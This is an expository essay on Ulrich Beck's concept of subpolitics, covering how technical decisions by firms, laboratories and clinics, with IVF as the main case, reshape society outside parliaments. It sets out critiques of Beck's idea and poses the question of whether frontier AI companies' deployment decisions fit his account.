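# Subpolitics: how decisions that change society move from legislatures to technology companies

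## What is subpolitics?

Subpolitics is the German sociologist Ulrich Beck's word for decisions that reshape society but are made by people outside the formal political system of parties, parliaments and governments. A company can practise subpolitics by automating its branches, or a laboratory by opening a new line of research. Beck also used the word for the courts, newspapers and protest groups that hinder such decisions. He set out the idea in 1986, in the last chapter of a book about industrial hazards, and returned to it throughout the 1990s. The book's 1992 English translation spells the word "sub-politics".

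### Beck and the risk society

Beck (1944–2015) held a chair of sociology at Bamberg when *Risikogesellschaft* came out in 1986. He moved to Munich in 1992, the year the book appeared in English as *Risk Society*, and later also taught at the London School of Economics. The German edition sold some 60,000 copies in five years. Scott Lash and Brian Wynne, who introduced the English edition, knew of very few post-war works of social science that had done as well, and most of those were textbooks. *Risk Society* is closer to a long essay. Beck (1992) describes it as "projective social theory", written "without any methodological safeguards", and compares himself to someone in the early nineteenth century trying to make out the industrial age while feudal society was still in place. His claims about politics are therefore a diagnosis, which needs to be checked against cases before anyone relies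 on it.

Beck used "risk society" to mean a society in which conflicts over who bears the hazards of industry overtake the older conflicts over who gets its wealth. His main examples are radioactivity and the toxins in air, water and food. People cannot see or taste most of these, so they depend on experts to learn that they have been affected, and the damage may appear only in their children. Private insurers will not cover a nuclear plant. Money buys limited protection, because the harm eventually reaches those who profited from causing it, which Beck calls the "boomerang effect". He dated the start of this change in West Germany to the early 1970s and thought it incomplete when he wrote. These hazards are political because, unlike earthquakes, they result from decisions, such as the decision to build a reactor. More than twenty years later, his *Critical Theory of World Risk Society* reduced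 the point to a relation between two people, one who takes a risk and another who lives with the consequences and can hardly defend himself against them. This raises the question of who gave the first person the right to decide.

### Politics and non-politics

On Beck's account, industrial society divided each person into two roles. As a *citoyen*, or citizen, a person votes, joins parties and gives or withholds consent to those who govern. As a *bourgeois*, the same person works, trades and invests for private ends. Parliament and government belonged to the citizen's role and needed citizens' consent, while business and research belonged to the bourgeois role and counted as non-politics. The freedom to invest and the freedom of research allowed a factory to install a new machine, or a chemist to pursue a new compound, without asking the electorate.

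This arrangement still needed legitimation, a reason for the people affected to accept decisions as rightfully made. Parliaments get it from elections, while business and science got it from the belief that technical progress is social progress and would eventually give everyone a better life. People also believed that technical and economic necessity determined the path of technology, which left nothing to vote on. Together, these beliefs amounted to consent in advance to results that nobody had yet described. As Beck writes, "Progress replaces voting." People could keep believing in progress despite lost skills, lost jobs and poisoned rivers, because they could treat these as side effects and weigh them against the rise in the standard of living.

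In the decades after the Second World War, the equation looked right to most West Germans, who watched economic growth rebuild their country and make once exclusive goods widely affordable, so Beck does not treat it as a simple deception. He thinks it held under two conditions: visible class inequality gave governments the obvious task of building the welfare state, and the effects of new technology stayed small enough for governments to deal with. Both conditions weakened from the 1970s. The welfare state had largely been built and was running into its limits, while reactors, microelectronics and genetics were likely to bring larger changes than anything on the parliamentary agenda.

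This division is neat enough to warrant some caution. *Incomplete Modernity*, Michael Rustin's review of the book for the American magazine *Dissent*, describes the political half as the realm where democratic decision-making is "the supposed norm". "Supposed" is fair, because Beck is describing how industrial society was meant to work, and he says himself that its democracy was always cut in half. Whether parliaments ever had the control over social change that they now seem to have lost is a separate question.

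### The third entity

Subpolitics arises when technical decisions affect society too much to count as non-political. A decision that changes how millions of people work, or that could make a region uninhabitable, is hard to keep treating as a firm's private business. Yet it does not become political either, because it is still made without prior debate or a vote. Beck concludes that techno-economic development becomes "a third entity" between politics and non-politics. It acquires the "precarious hybrid status" of a subpolitics, in which the scope of the social changes "varies inversely" with their legitimation.

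That last phrase describes two changes that Beck thinks happen together, though he measures neither. For example, a chemical company's decisions reached further in 1985 than in 1955, because its products were now in the soil and the food of people who never bought them. Over the same period, the belief in progress that had stood in for those people's consent weakened and nothing replaced it, so there were fewer grounds for accepting the company's decisions. Beck insists that the company could still carry them out as before. The technology arrives even when the public is uneasy and hearings take place. Medicine is his extreme case, since a clinic can put a new procedure into practice before the public debate about it has properly begun.

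In this account, society can change without anyone intending it. Managers try to keep a market and researchers try to solve a problem, and their work changes how people live as a side effect. Beck locates the making of the future in "research laboratories and executive suites", which he says ignore parliament more than they oppose it. Politicians then have to explain to voters a development they did not plan, and soften it where they can.

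In *Politik i det refleksive moderne*, the sociologists Holzer and Sørensen trace the "politics" in "subpolitics" to Beck's definition of politics as creating and changing the conditions people live under. The traditional view defines politics more narrowly, as defending and justifying rule, power and interests. By Beck's definition, a semiconductor firm is political, but it does not have to justify itself through democratic procedures, as ordinary politics does. The prefix "sub" marks this difference and does not mean that the firm's decisions matter less.

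The weakness of such a wide definition is that if every decision with social effects is political, the word no longer distinguishes political decisions from others. Holzer and Sørensen make this objection to two neighbouring theories, Anthony Giddens's "life politics", which treats lifestyle choices as political, and Michael Greven's "political society". They suggest a stricter test, that politics produces decisions which bind a whole group, including whoever makes them. A person's decision to marry fails this test, and so does a company's decision to change a product, because nobody has a legal duty to obey it. But if everyone has to live with the result and no one affected can realistically opt out, the company's decision is close to binding. The most defensible core of Beck's idea seems to be that people with no mandate to bind anyone make decisions that bind in practice. This narrower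 idea leaves out much that Beck was willing to include.

### Two senses of one word

So far this section has described techno-economic subpolitics, which companies, laboratories and professions conduct. Beck gives the cash machine as an example. When banks installed cash machines, customers took over part of the tellers' paid work without pay, and in return they could use their accounts at all hours. This changed tellers' work and customers' daily habits, but in Beck's account parliaments never vote on whether to introduce such microelectronics. At most they vote on whether to subsidise it for the sake of the national economy and jobs.

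The same chapter of *Risk Society* also uses the word for something that looks almost like the opposite. In citizen subpolitics, courts, media, protest movements, employees and consumers intervene in decisions outside the formal political system, often as a check on a company or the state. One example is the West German conflict over reprocessing plants, which recover usable material from spent nuclear fuel. For decades, employers and trade unions had settled how the country would absorb new technology. In this conflict, Beck says, they were in "the spectators' gallery", while local protest groups confronted the state directly. Many of the protesters were nuclear engineers or physicians who could supply journalists and judges with technical arguments. Beck also includes private life among the arenas of subpolitics, because couples who decide whether to have children also unintentionally decide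 what a pension system will cost.

Holzer and Sørensen call subpolitics Janus-faced and distinguish a "passive" form from an "active" one. Passive subpolitics is the influence that firms and scientists have without anyone routinely examining it or asking them to justify it, while active subpolitics arises in open conflict about where society should go. The distinction is sound, though "passive" is a slightly misleading label for activities such as building a reactor. They also point out the difficulty that Beck uses "subpolitics" both for situations where alternatives and new coalitions appear and for those where nobody discusses alternatives and democratic control is missing.

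As long as everyone believes that technology follows a necessary path, a company's decisions do not look like choices. When protesters show that a plant could run with lower emissions, they turn a supposed necessity into one option among several, and the company then has to give reasons for it. Both kinds of subpolitics depend on constitutional freedoms, the company's on freedom of investment and the protesters' on freedom of speech and access to the courts, and neither has a mandate from an election. The most important difference is that a company can act alone, as a bank does when it installs the machines, while a protest group usually has to persuade a judge, a minister or a large number of customers before anything changes.

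### From the laboratory to the street

Over the following decade Beck's emphasis moved towards citizens, partly because of the end of the Cold War. In a lecture in Prague in June 1995, Beck (1996) argued that the collapse of the East had also broken the settled principles of Western politics, just when the West was celebrating its triumph, and so had reopened questions in almost every political field. He had already developed this idea in a book published in German in 1993 and in English in 1997 as *The Reinvention of Politics*. The publisher's summary puts an active, devolved civil society at the centre and counts technology, environmental protest, the family and gender relations as subpolitics. Beck now argued that anyone who watches only elections and parliamentary debates is looking for politics in the wrong places.

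The 1997 translation defines subpolitics as "arrangement from below", which reflects the new emphasis. The passage reproduced in Law Insider's *Sub-politics definition* applies the phrase to disabled activists who occupied the surroundings of courthouses, legislatures and public transport in American cities. The phrase does not fit the board of a chemical company. *World Risk Society* (1999), a collection of Beck's essays, has a chapter on subpolitics subtitled "Ecology and the Disintegration of Institutional Power". In these years Beck also extended the concept across national borders. Holzer and Sørensen quote a definition from 1996 that places subpolitics outside and beyond the representative institutions of the nation-state. Their own examples of the active form include campaigning organisations, political shopping and ethical investment.

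Beck himself had doubts about how far subpolitics could go. In the seventh chapter of his 1993 book, translated into Slovenian as *Izumitev političnega*, he asks whether subpolitics stops exactly where the serious questions of power begin, with armies, foreign policy, economic growth and unemployment. He also asks whether it can survive without the law and money that the state provides. If it cannot, citizens who want to act from below need a working political centre, which is the opposite of what his readers had taken him to argue.

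Companies remained part of Beck's account. An appreciation of Beck published in openDemocracy after his death credits him with the view that politics had become a struggle between campaigning organisations and corporations for control of the state and of international institutions. Its author adds that the corporations still had the power, while the campaigners had the trust. But the change of emphasis makes Beck easy to misquote, because a sentence about subpolitics from 1986 may be a complaint about unaccountable laboratories, while one from 1997 may be praise for their opponents.

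### The question for AI

In 1986, Beck had microelectronics, nuclear reactors and human genetics in mind. Today the most obvious comparison is with frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models can write, program and answer questions on many subjects, whereas older software did one fixed task. The company that owns a model also sets its deployment terms, which specify who can use it, for what purposes and with what safeguards. So the company initially decides whether a school, a bank or an army may use the model.

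Most terms of sale that businesses set don't matter to a theory of democracy. Beck's idea applies to frontier AI companies only if their decisions change the conditions under which other people live, and those people have no vote, mandate or consent that makes the decisions legitimate. Do the companies fit that description? Legislatures have since passed laws on AI. Have those laws returned any of the decisions to public bodies, or do the companies still decide while governments justify the results and soften their effects?

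## How do decisions that change society escape a vote?

Beck describes the mechanism in pieces across the eighth chapter of *Risk Society*, in a few pages on technology policy and a much longer case study of medicine. Read together, they explain how a private choice can become public only once it is hard to undo.

### Investment, secrecy and jobs

Suppose that in 1980 a West German car maker considers developing a computer-controlled assembly line that needs only a third of the usual workers. Companies are free to invest and researchers are free to choose their projects, so the car maker and university engineers can work on it without asking voters. The government can offer them grants, but it doesn't choose what they build. Beck thinks industry has two advantages over the state, because companies decide where to invest and they alone put the technology to use.

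The car maker also has reason to keep its plan secret, because a competitor could copy it or act first. When choosing a technology is also an investment decision, commercial secrecy covers both, and politicians learn of the decision after the company has made it. Beck probably exaggerates how little outsiders can find out, since patents and scientific papers reveal a good deal. But a patent doesn't show whether the company will build the line, how soon, or how many people it will dismiss.

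Once the line exists, it has to earn back its cost. Anyone who objects now puts the capital and the remaining jobs at risk, and makes trouble for a government that has promised voters growth and employment. Beck was writing at a time of mass unemployment, which he thought made governments even more reluctant to interfere with employers. Critics also have to argue from effects that are hard to predict and may take years to appear, while the company can point to the people it already employs.

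Outsiders can't object to a company's plan while it is still cheap to change, because they don't know about it. By the time they find out, changing it would mean losing money and jobs. Any firm with competitors and creditors would behave in much the same way, so this doesn't require a conspiracy or even an unusually selfish company.

### A state that arrives late

Public authorities therefore respond late. Beck quotes Martin Jänicke, who said in 1979 that today's industrial problems come from yesterday's investments and the inventions of the day before. Countermeasures, he argued, arrive tomorrow at best and perhaps begin to work the day after. In his review of the book, Rustin describes the state in Beck's account as an "ineffective, post-facto regulator".

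The delay would matter less if the company remained responsible for the results. Beck complains that industrial society assigns production to business and its side effects to government. Governments that can't control the harm therefore answer for it instead of the companies that cause it. In the example, the car maker decides to do without two-thirds of its assembly workers, and the labour ministry pays for their retraining and tells them why the change was necessary. The company can keep deciding freely only as long as someone with an electoral mandate defends the outcome to voters, which is why Beck calls the legitimacy of industry's decisions "borrowed".

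A government in this position often has to deal with a harm without interfering with its source. In the early 1980s, West Germans were alarmed about their dying forests and expected the state to act. Acting would have meant intervening in industry, which the government had more or less promised not to do. Beck cites the long disputes over catalytic converters and motorway speed limits as examples of what followed.

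Beck doesn't think the state is helpless, though. Because governments are responsible for side effects, every newly recognised hazard gives them a reason to intervene. They can also find allies, since businesses rarely share a single interest in such matters. For example, a limit on exhaust fumes costs one manufacturer money and brings customers to another. Beck thinks parliaments could use these divisions to win back some influence. In his account, then, lateness is a strong tendency that governments can sometimes overcome.

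### Consent in advance

Beck argues that few people objected to this arrangement for so long because they believed in progress, a belief he says "replaces voting". In technology policy, people called lost jobs and other harm the "social consequences" of a technology. They could then treat the harm as a problem for particular groups, who might deserve help, without disputing the technology itself. At the car maker, the trade union would bargain over redundancy pay and retraining but would not ask whether the company should install the line at all. According to Beck, unions and employers fought over the consequences but agreed on the technology, and they united against anyone they suspected of "Luddism". He adds that the political left also believed in progress until quite recently, even though it criticized capitalism.

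Beck likens belief in progress to a religion and calls progress "a blank page as a political program". The decline of that belief poses a problem for his argument. If progress had really taken the place of voting, a loss of belief in it should have stopped something, much as losing an election removes a government. But genetic engineering went ahead despite the doubts. Beck compares the debates about it to an obituary, because the research had begun long before and no committee had ever considered whether it should begin.

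The difficulty goes away if we separate why people accepted the decisions from how companies could carry them out, which Beck tends to treat as one question. People accepted the decisions because they believed in progress. Companies could carry them out because they had property rights, secrecy and sunk capital. When the belief fades, companies keep this ability but lose public acceptance, so they have to defend themselves. Beck mentions chemical companies that answered public accusations with full-page announcements. He expected customers to punish firms that argued badly, although he saw only the beginnings of this and blamed unemployment for the slow start.

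### Medicine as the extreme case

A car maker has to deal with a union, and its engineers work to criteria that managers set. Doctors in a clinic have fewer outsiders to satisfy, which is why Beck uses medicine as his purest example of subpolitics.

Some of the social changes Beck describes resulted from medical success. At the start of the twentieth century, 40 out of every 100 patients died of acute illnesses. By 1980 these illnesses caused only 1 per cent of deaths, while the share of deaths from chronic illness had risen from 46 to over 80 per cent. Doctors had also become much better at detecting disease than at curing it. More people therefore lived for years with a diagnosis and no cure, and their families, employers and schools had to cope without any preparation. Beck argues that medicine has rearranged society on a scale few laws can match, though he doesn't regret the lives it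 saved.

His main example is in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which was new at the time. Doctors give a woman hormones so that several eggs ripen at once, then remove the eggs, fertilise them in a laboratory dish and transfer an embryo to the womb two or three days later. IVF was meant to help infertile couples, but once embryos existed outside the body, people could also freeze them, examine them for disease, choose between them or use them for research. A single woman could have a child whose father was an anonymous donor, which raised questions about descent, maintenance and inheritance that no law had yet settled. Most clinics treated only married couples, so in practice the clinics also decided who could become a parent through IVF.

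When Beck was writing, expert commissions in West Germany and elsewhere were still drafting their final reports on all this, while the clinics had long waiting lists. In the English translation, Beck reports more than 70 births in Germany from 1978 to 1982 and more than 500 by early 1984, with over 600 children in total.

These figures need some care. Germany's first IVF baby was born in spring 1982, at the university hospital in Erlangen. Only nine groups worldwide had reported live IVF births by July of that year, according to *The Evolving Concept of Poor-Prognosis for Women Undertaking IVF*. The Czech translation of Beck's book, *Riziková společnost* (2011), places only the 600 children in West Germany and names no country for the 70 births. That version is more plausible, and the 70 births are probably a world total. Even so, 600 children in under two years seems a lot for a country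 that had five IVF centres in 1982. Beck's argument depends on the order of events rather than the exact numbers, and he was right that doctors were treating patients while the commissions were still writing. Norway, which *Minor changes in the incidence of primary and secondary involuntary childlessness* identifies as the first country to regulate IVF, did so in 1987, nine years after the world's first IVF birth.

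Deutsches IVF-Register (2022), which collects data on German treatments, counts over 364,000 children born through IVF in forty years and estimates that almost every school class has at least one of these children.

### Its own parliament and its own government

Other professions also have expert knowledge, so Beck has to explain why doctors can do what engineers or social workers can't. He says a profession needs secure access to research, where new techniques come from, and a large say in training, so that the next generation learns its standards. The third and hardest requirement is that its members apply their knowledge in organisations the profession itself controls. Social workers and nurses don't control the research in their fields. Social scientists do research, but other people apply it. Engineers usually apply their knowledge according to a company's criteria. Only doctors have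 an institution, the clinic, where the same profession makes discoveries, teaches them and tries them on patients.

Beck writes that medicine is "its own parliament and its own government" in matters of medical progress. Doctors act as a parliament when they set the norms, including what counts as an illness or an improvement, and as a government when they carry those norms out. Even the courts provide only a limited check, because a judge deciding whether a doctor made a professional error must rely on other doctors to say what good practice is.

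One of Beck's examples is the definition of death. Once surgeons and machines could keep a heart beating after the brain had failed, somebody had to decide whether such a patient was alive. Medicine had created the question, and lawmakers could answer it only with medical criteria. New treatments also change what patients and the public expect of doctors, so the profession helps set the standard by which outsiders judge it.

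The history of German IVF data gives this claim some support. In 1982 all five of the country's centres belonged to universities, and Deutsches IVF-Register began when one professor persuaded them to record their treatments together. So the people who developed and provided the treatment also assembled the evidence about it. Decades later, Kadi and Wiesing, in *The German IVF Register as an Instrument to Document Assisted Reproductive Technologies*, found that the register still did not adequately inform the public, political decision-makers or prospective patients. It published no success rates for individual centres, and until 2015 it had no summary that a layperson could follow. They also found that other countries documented the treatment considerably better, which suggests that doctors' control over knowledge is avoidable, because clinics can do the same work and disclose more.

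Control over knowledge matters most at the start, when critics have little evidence. Nobody can study how a treatment affects families until some families have used it. Until then, critics can only raise fears about a technique that doctors can already use. Beck compares this to a legislature that debates its laws only after they take effect, because it can't see what they do until then.

In *Ganz normale Familien*, the sociologist Elisabeth Beck-Gernsheim (1987) observed that IVF practitioners justified their work by appealing to progress, the benefit to humanity and, above all, the desperate couples hoping for a place on a waiting list. The couples' consent was real, and it was a better justification than a vague faith in the future, but it covered only their own treatment. They couldn't agree on behalf of the child, or of everyone else who would live in a society where embryos can be stored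 and selected.

This reply still exposes a gap in Beck's account. He shows that no public decision came first, but he doesn't say which medical decisions the public should have been able to make. Private choices often add up to large social changes, and few people would want a vote on each of them. Requiring parliament to approve every new treatment in advance would also have kept some of those couples childless.

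### Direct and indirect power

Beck distinguishes politics from subpolitics most sharply by the means they use. Politics works indirectly, because a government that passes a law, spends money or informs people, for example by advising consumers, then has to wait for officials, companies and citizens to respond. The wait frustrates anyone who wants results, but it gives others time to monitor, correct or soften the policy. Subpolitics works directly, so a clinic that has decided to offer a new treatment can give it to the next patient. The people who make the rule also carry it out, without the separation of powers that a constitution imposes on a state.

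He finds it ironic that parliament was debating how to reduce the cost of the health system while research and practice in the clinics were changing what a family is. If a government had introduced a change of that size without telling parliament or the public, it would have caused a scandal.

The early history of IVF shows that withholding public money, one of the indirect means, can have little effect. Robert Edwards, Patrick Steptoe and Jean Purdy, the British team behind the first IVF birth, had to leave their base in Oldham after Steptoe reached retirement age. *The Evolution of In Vitro Fertilization Practices in Saudi Arabia* recounts that the National Health Service didn't support the move. IVF still spread quickly around the world. The refusal may have inconvenienced the pioneers, but other teams could take up the technique. A ban is a stronger measure than a refusal to pay, so this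 case is little evidence of whether legislation could have stopped them.

Beck also overstates the contrast. Clinics need buildings, licensed doctors and funding, and states influence all three. His point still holds for the decision itself, which needs no further approval once these are in place.

### Change without a plan

In Beck's view, a small group of medical researchers can transform society without gaining any influence from it. A salaried doctor who works on human genetics is an employee like any other, whom a superior can instruct, monitor, replace or dismiss. The doctor's career depends on progress as colleagues define it. They don't assess the work's effect on family life, and the doctor may never think about it. Beck contrasts this with politics, where officeholders can at least in principle know what they are doing and have the power that goes with it.

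For the same reason, he is skeptical of appeals to the ethics of individual scientists. He compares them to treating the monarchy's power as a question of the royal family's morals. Even conscientious doctors introduce treatments that nobody outside medicine has approved, much as a well-behaved king still rules without a mandate.

Beck is less charitable to the people at the top. Near the end of the chapter, he describes businessmen and scientists who work daily on plans to overturn the social order and then, with an innocent face, deny any responsibility for what those plans decide. That is hard to reconcile with the unsuspecting geneticist. Perhaps the difference is one of rank, since a researcher may see only a technical problem, while a director has read the market forecast but leaves the social effects to someone else. In either case, those effects have no official place in the decision.

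### Five conditions

The five conditions below restate Beck's argument so that readers can compare it with particular cases. Each condition is accompanied by the evidence that would count against it. Beck did not write a checklist himself, and his chapter is too polemical to serve as one.

1. **The decision changes how many people live.** It must affect people who neither took the decision nor chose the product. The condition fails if the effects stay with the buyers, or if others can avoid them at little cost. It also fails if the same change would have come about whatever this particular company or clinic had done, because then its decision made no difference.

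2. **No vote or public consent comes first.** A law that authorised the specific step would count against this, as would a licence from a publicly accountable body that could have refused it. Sales figures and patients' signatures would not, since they show only that the users agreed. Nor would a hearing held after the launch.

3. **One organisation holds the research, the application and the knowledge needed to judge them.** The test is whether outsiders can reach a verdict of their own. If regulators, courts or independent researchers can examine the technology without relying on the organisation's data and standards, the condition doesn't hold, even if the organisation knows more than they do.

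4. **Public bodies come afterwards, to justify or cushion.** Retraining schemes, compensation and speeches about national competitiveness all fit this description. A government that set the direction beforehand doesn't fit it. Neither does one that arrived late but then stopped the technology or took over the decision about how people may use it.

5. **The deciders treat the social effects as side effects, not as policy.** Minutes, plans or public statements in which they set out to change society, and choose between different ways of doing so, would be evidence against this. Such evidence would weaken Beck's description without making the decision any more democratic, because people who deliberately remake society without a mandate are a greater problem for democracy than people who do it by accident.

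Even Beck's own examples don't meet all five conditions equally well. IVF in the early 1980s comes closest. The cash machine meets the first two, but it fails the third when a bank buys its machines from a manufacturer and so doesn't control the research behind them. The third condition is therefore better understood as making a decision harder to challenge than as a requirement for subpolitics. The first two are essential, because a decision that affects nobody else needs no public consent, and one that the public has already approved is ordinary politics.

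The second condition is the hardest to apply. A parliament that could have legislated but didn't may have been ignorant, or it may have been content to let companies and clinics go ahead. Beck tends to assume ignorance, but telling which it was in each case requires checking the record of what the parliament knew at the time.

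## Did parliaments ever hold these decisions?

In *Risk Society*, Beck writes that "the potential for structuring society migrates from the political system" to science, technology and business. In the same chapter he says several times that democratic rules never applied to business and research. These statements can't both be literally true, because this power could only migrate from the political system if the political system once held it.

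Whether parliaments ever held these decisions affects what anyone should do about the problem. If parliaments lost a power they once used, they could demand it back. If companies had it all along, a law that brings their technical decisions under public control gives parliament a new power, and describing that power as "returned" would be misleading.

### Three readings of "migration"

Taken literally, "migration" means that parliaments used to make these decisions and companies now make them. To show this, a historian would need to find parliaments that voted to approve or refuse new technologies, and companies that later introduced similar ones without parliamentary approval. British railways would count as evidence of the earlier period. In the nineteenth century, a promoter normally needed an Act of Parliament for each line, mainly to buy land from unwilling owners, and Parliament rejected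 some schemes. But a mill owner needed no Act to install power looms. Beck gives no example of a parliament that used to approve technologies and then stopped.

Beck's evidence for a loss is the history of the welfare state. He says governments gained power over markets during the first two-thirds of the twentieth century, as they expanded schools, improved infrastructure and protected people against unemployment. Then investors responded to rising wage and benefit costs by investing less or by automating, while markets and pollution spread beyond the control of any one state. If he is right, governments lost the capacity to insure people and correct markets. Parliaments had never chosen which machines car makers used, even in 1960, when they could pay for generous pensions.

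Parliaments also lost power in ways that had little to do with scientific research. Beck reports a common complaint that party leaders and ministries had taken over decisions which the constitution gave to elected deputies, and that organised interest groups prepared decisions for politicians to defend as their own. Disputes over nuclear plants regularly went to court. Parties could also rely less on their voters. Beck puts the share of swing voters in Germany at roughly 10 per cent in 1963 and at 20 to 40 per cent when he was writing. He counts some of this as a success of democracy, because a government can command less when citizens sue, organise and publish.

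On another reading, companies always had the power to choose technologies, and that power grew without any being transferred from parliaments. Supporting this reading requires evidence that companies' legal freedom stayed much the same and that their decisions came to affect more people, or to affect them more deeply. Beck explicitly makes the first claim, and for the second he points to microelectronics, reactors and human genetics. "Migration" would then mean that companies became more important relative to parliaments. In the same way, a town council becomes less important if the town's only factory triples in size, even though the council keeps all its powers.

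The weak point in Beck's argument is its comparison with the past. He thinks governments could manage the effects of technology until about the 1970s. But factories and railways changed life in the nineteenth century at least as much as cash machines did in the 1980s, and governments didn't manage those changes especially well. Beck has no measure of how far technology's effects reached over time, which he would need to support the comparison.

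The remaining possibility is that lawmakers knowingly delegated the decisions to others. Evidence for this would be a law or constitutional clause that grants the freedom to decide, a record showing that lawmakers understood what they were granting, and some way to take it back. Beck says that society "delegated" part of its decision-making to the freedom to invest and the freedom to research. His clearest case is wage bargaining in Germany, where the state left central questions of employment to unions and employers and bound itself to stay neutral between them.

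The idea that parliament delegated its decisions describes wage bargaining better than scientific research. Parliament does not grant constitutional freedoms and can't always withdraw them. West Germany's constitution let lawmakers define the limits of property by statute, but its guarantee of free research had no such clause, so lawmakers could change the rules for a factory more easily than they could stop a line of research.

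Beck's chapter supports the growth reading best. Constitutional freedoms meant that companies and researchers needed no one's permission. The welfare state's difficulties weakened governments at the same time, which may be why the change looked to Beck like a migration. He himself undermines the literal version by calling the idea of a steering centre a fiction. He says election campaigns keep it alive, because parties claim credit for everything good that happened in their term and blame their opponents for everything bad. Holzer and Sørensen similarly write that the premise of politics steering society no longer holds, "if it ever did".

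### Who said it before Beck

Others had argued before Beck that elected politicians decide less than they seem to. The German sociologist Helmut Schelsky claimed in 1961 that in a scientific civilisation technical requirements replace political will. He thought a minister with good enough experts would find only one correct answer, and a vote could do little more than confirm it. Jürgen Habermas replied in *Technology and Science as "Ideology"* (1968) that this necessity was largely an appearance, which suited those in power because it kept public debate away from the question of how people want to live.

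Beck is much closer to Habermas. He even thinks microelectronics refuted the belief in technical necessity, because a programmable device can serve many different ways of organising work, and a company has to know which one it wants before it can use the device properly. Schelsky worried about experts taking over decisions inside the state, whereas Beck looks at firms and clinics, where the state had never made the decisions.

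The American political scientist Charles Lindblom had anticipated him in that respect. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), Lindblom argued that business executives make decisions of public importance when they choose technologies, factory sites and the organisation of work. Customers control some of these choices through what they buy, but executives keep a good deal of discretion. Governments can't order firms to invest, and they suffer at elections when firms don't, so they offer inducements. Lindblom called this the privileged position of business. He treated it as a normal feature of market societies, which is another reason to doubt that the power had recently moved from parliaments to companies.

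The American political theorist Langdon Winner reached a view similar to Beck's through his work on technology. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977) and his essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), he compared technologies to legislation, since both set a framework for how people live that may last for generations. One of his examples is the mechanical tomato harvester developed at the University of California. It favoured large farms, and many small growers and farm workers lost their livelihoods. Winner saw no plot behind this, but people would have argued at length over a law with the same effects.

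Beck added little to Lindblom's account of the discretion companies have. He mainly explained why the arrangement becomes unstable. In Lindblom's version, business keeps its privileged position more or less indefinitely, while in Beck's, companies have to defend their decisions once hazards spread and belief in progress fades. Beck also used "subpolitics" for the actions of the people who force companies to defend themselves. This makes the term harder to use, but it let him treat laboratory research and the protests against it as parts of one development.

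Beck also differed from the existing literature on the decline of parliament, which he thought still treated the state as the only place where politics could happen. He included Marxists who reduced the state to a management committee of the ruling class, since even they kept it at the centre of their account. Against them, he argued that developed capitalism had proved compatible with political systems as different as those of Sweden, Chile, France and Germany.

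### What makes a laboratory's work political?

In Chapter 7 of *The Reinvention of Politics*, Beck admits that his broad definition of politics may defeat his argument. He quotes the political scientist Klaus von Beyme, who thought the insight "everything is politics" misleads people unless they add that everything is also economics or culture.

Beck answers by distinguishing politics that follows rules from politics that changes them. He compares the first to skat, a German card game in which players can be inventive and still keep to the rules. In the second, some players try to replace the rules during the game while the others carry on playing skat. Beck thinks politics had looked like this since the end of the Cold War. Parties competed for office in the usual way, while others disputed what a government, a profession or a firm should be.

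The distinction is useful, but it ranks political acts by how much they change and doesn't restore the boundary that von Beyme asked for between political and non-political acts. It is also hard to reconcile with Beck's 1986 argument. In the table that accompanies the distinction, Beck puts ordinary expert and technocratic work on the rule-following side, and reserves the rule-changing side for people who reform their profession from within or treat their work as political action. A clinic that introduces a new treatment in the usual way would therefore be following rules, although in 1986 it was his main example of who transforms society.

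Gerard de Vries (2007), in *What is political in sub-politics*, instead criticises science and technology studies, the field that examines how researchers and engineers produce knowledge, and especially its scholars who wanted citizens to take part in technical decisions. De Vries argues that they adopted a conception of politics modelled on the old sovereign, in which everyone who acts politically is a "mini-king" with preferences and plans that he wants others to carry out. Drawing on Aristotle, he says that this conception leaves out the object of politics, meaning what the political activity is about, and that scholars should study that object as carefully as the object of an experiment.

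Beck is only partly open to this criticism. He mocks the "democratic monarchy" in which voters choose a ruler and then expect to be ruled, and he says that medicine has no identifiable place where anyone decides on its social effects. But de Vries does show that asking whether parliaments ever held these decisions assumes the decisions already existed and only had to be assigned to someone. No parliament could have decided what to do with a frozen embryo before doctors could fertilise an egg outside the body. For a new technology, then, a literal transfer of decisions is close to impossible, and the most a parliament can have lost is the chance to act early.

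In his reply, *Turning Around Politics* (2007), the French sociologist Bruno Latour distinguishes five meanings of "political". In the first, a discovery is political as soon as it changes what people have to live with, as microbes did, even if nobody outside the laboratory has noticed. In the second, an issue becomes political when the existing rules fail and the people affected have to find new ones. The other three cover issues that touch the authority or survival of a state, issues that an accepted procedure can settle, and issues that have become routines nobody questions. An issue can pass through several of these senses, in any order. Latour later used the levees of New Orleans as an example. Engineers had settled their shape as a matter of routine until Hurricane Katrina in 2005, when the levees became a public problem and then a test of whether the president could protect his citizens.

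Latour's stages are a better description than a single border between politics and non-politics, because parliament can be absent at one stage and decisive at another. But the stages alone are less help with Beck's question, because they don't tell us whether the engineers had any right to settle an issue. This weakness is common in Latour's field. Brown observes in *Politicizing Science* that most scholars in the field have examined the concepts of science and technology far more closely than those of politics and democracy.

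### Influence and conflict

In a 2003 article, Holzer and Sørensen set the word "political" aside and asked how people outside the political system get others to go along with them. Their answer is influence, which has two main sources. One is sanctions, which include both rewards and penalties. A company can promise to build a plant or threaten to close one, and consumers can buy its products or boycott them. The other is the ability to absorb uncertainty for others. If a panel of toxicologists declares a dose safe, a minister can act on the verdict without repeating the studies, and mostly won't hear about any doubts the panel had.

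This account covers both companies and their critics while still distinguishing what they do. It also counts against the idea that decisions literally moved from parliaments to companies, because Holzer and Sørensen conclude that the political system can't monopolise influence over society and that sociologists should stop describing it as the centre. Their account is less helpful on legitimacy. A company's offer of jobs may explain why a government gives way, but people affected by the result may still ask who gave the company the right to influence it. Beck's term "subpolitics" keeps that question open in a way that "influence" alone doesn't.

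Chantal Mouffe, a Belgian political theorist, thinks Beck overlooked power altogether. She uses "the political" to mean conflict between groups whose aims can't be fully reconciled. In *On the Political* (2005), she argues that Beck and Giddens describe a society in which the old opposing groups have dissolved and people work through their disagreements with doubt and dialogue. In her view, this makes those who resist the change seem backward, when they may simply be opponents with a different project. And if hazards are side effects of modernisation in general, nobody has to ask which economic interests profit from them and would have to be defeated.

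Mouffe's criticism is partly unfair to the earlier book, *Risk Society*, in which Beck writes that risks always have winners as well as losers, and that disputes about how to organise a workplace are always about power. He also says that the potential to overthrow social conditions, which Marx had ascribed to the proletariat, was now building up in technological subpolitics under the protection of the state. Her criticism fits his writing of the 1990s better, when he had more to say about citizens than about owners. She is also right about a gap in both periods, since Beck rarely explains why one group of companies wins and another loses. Lousley's *Risk and Power* similarly criticises his later idea that global risks force people into a common world as abstract and inattentive to relations of power.

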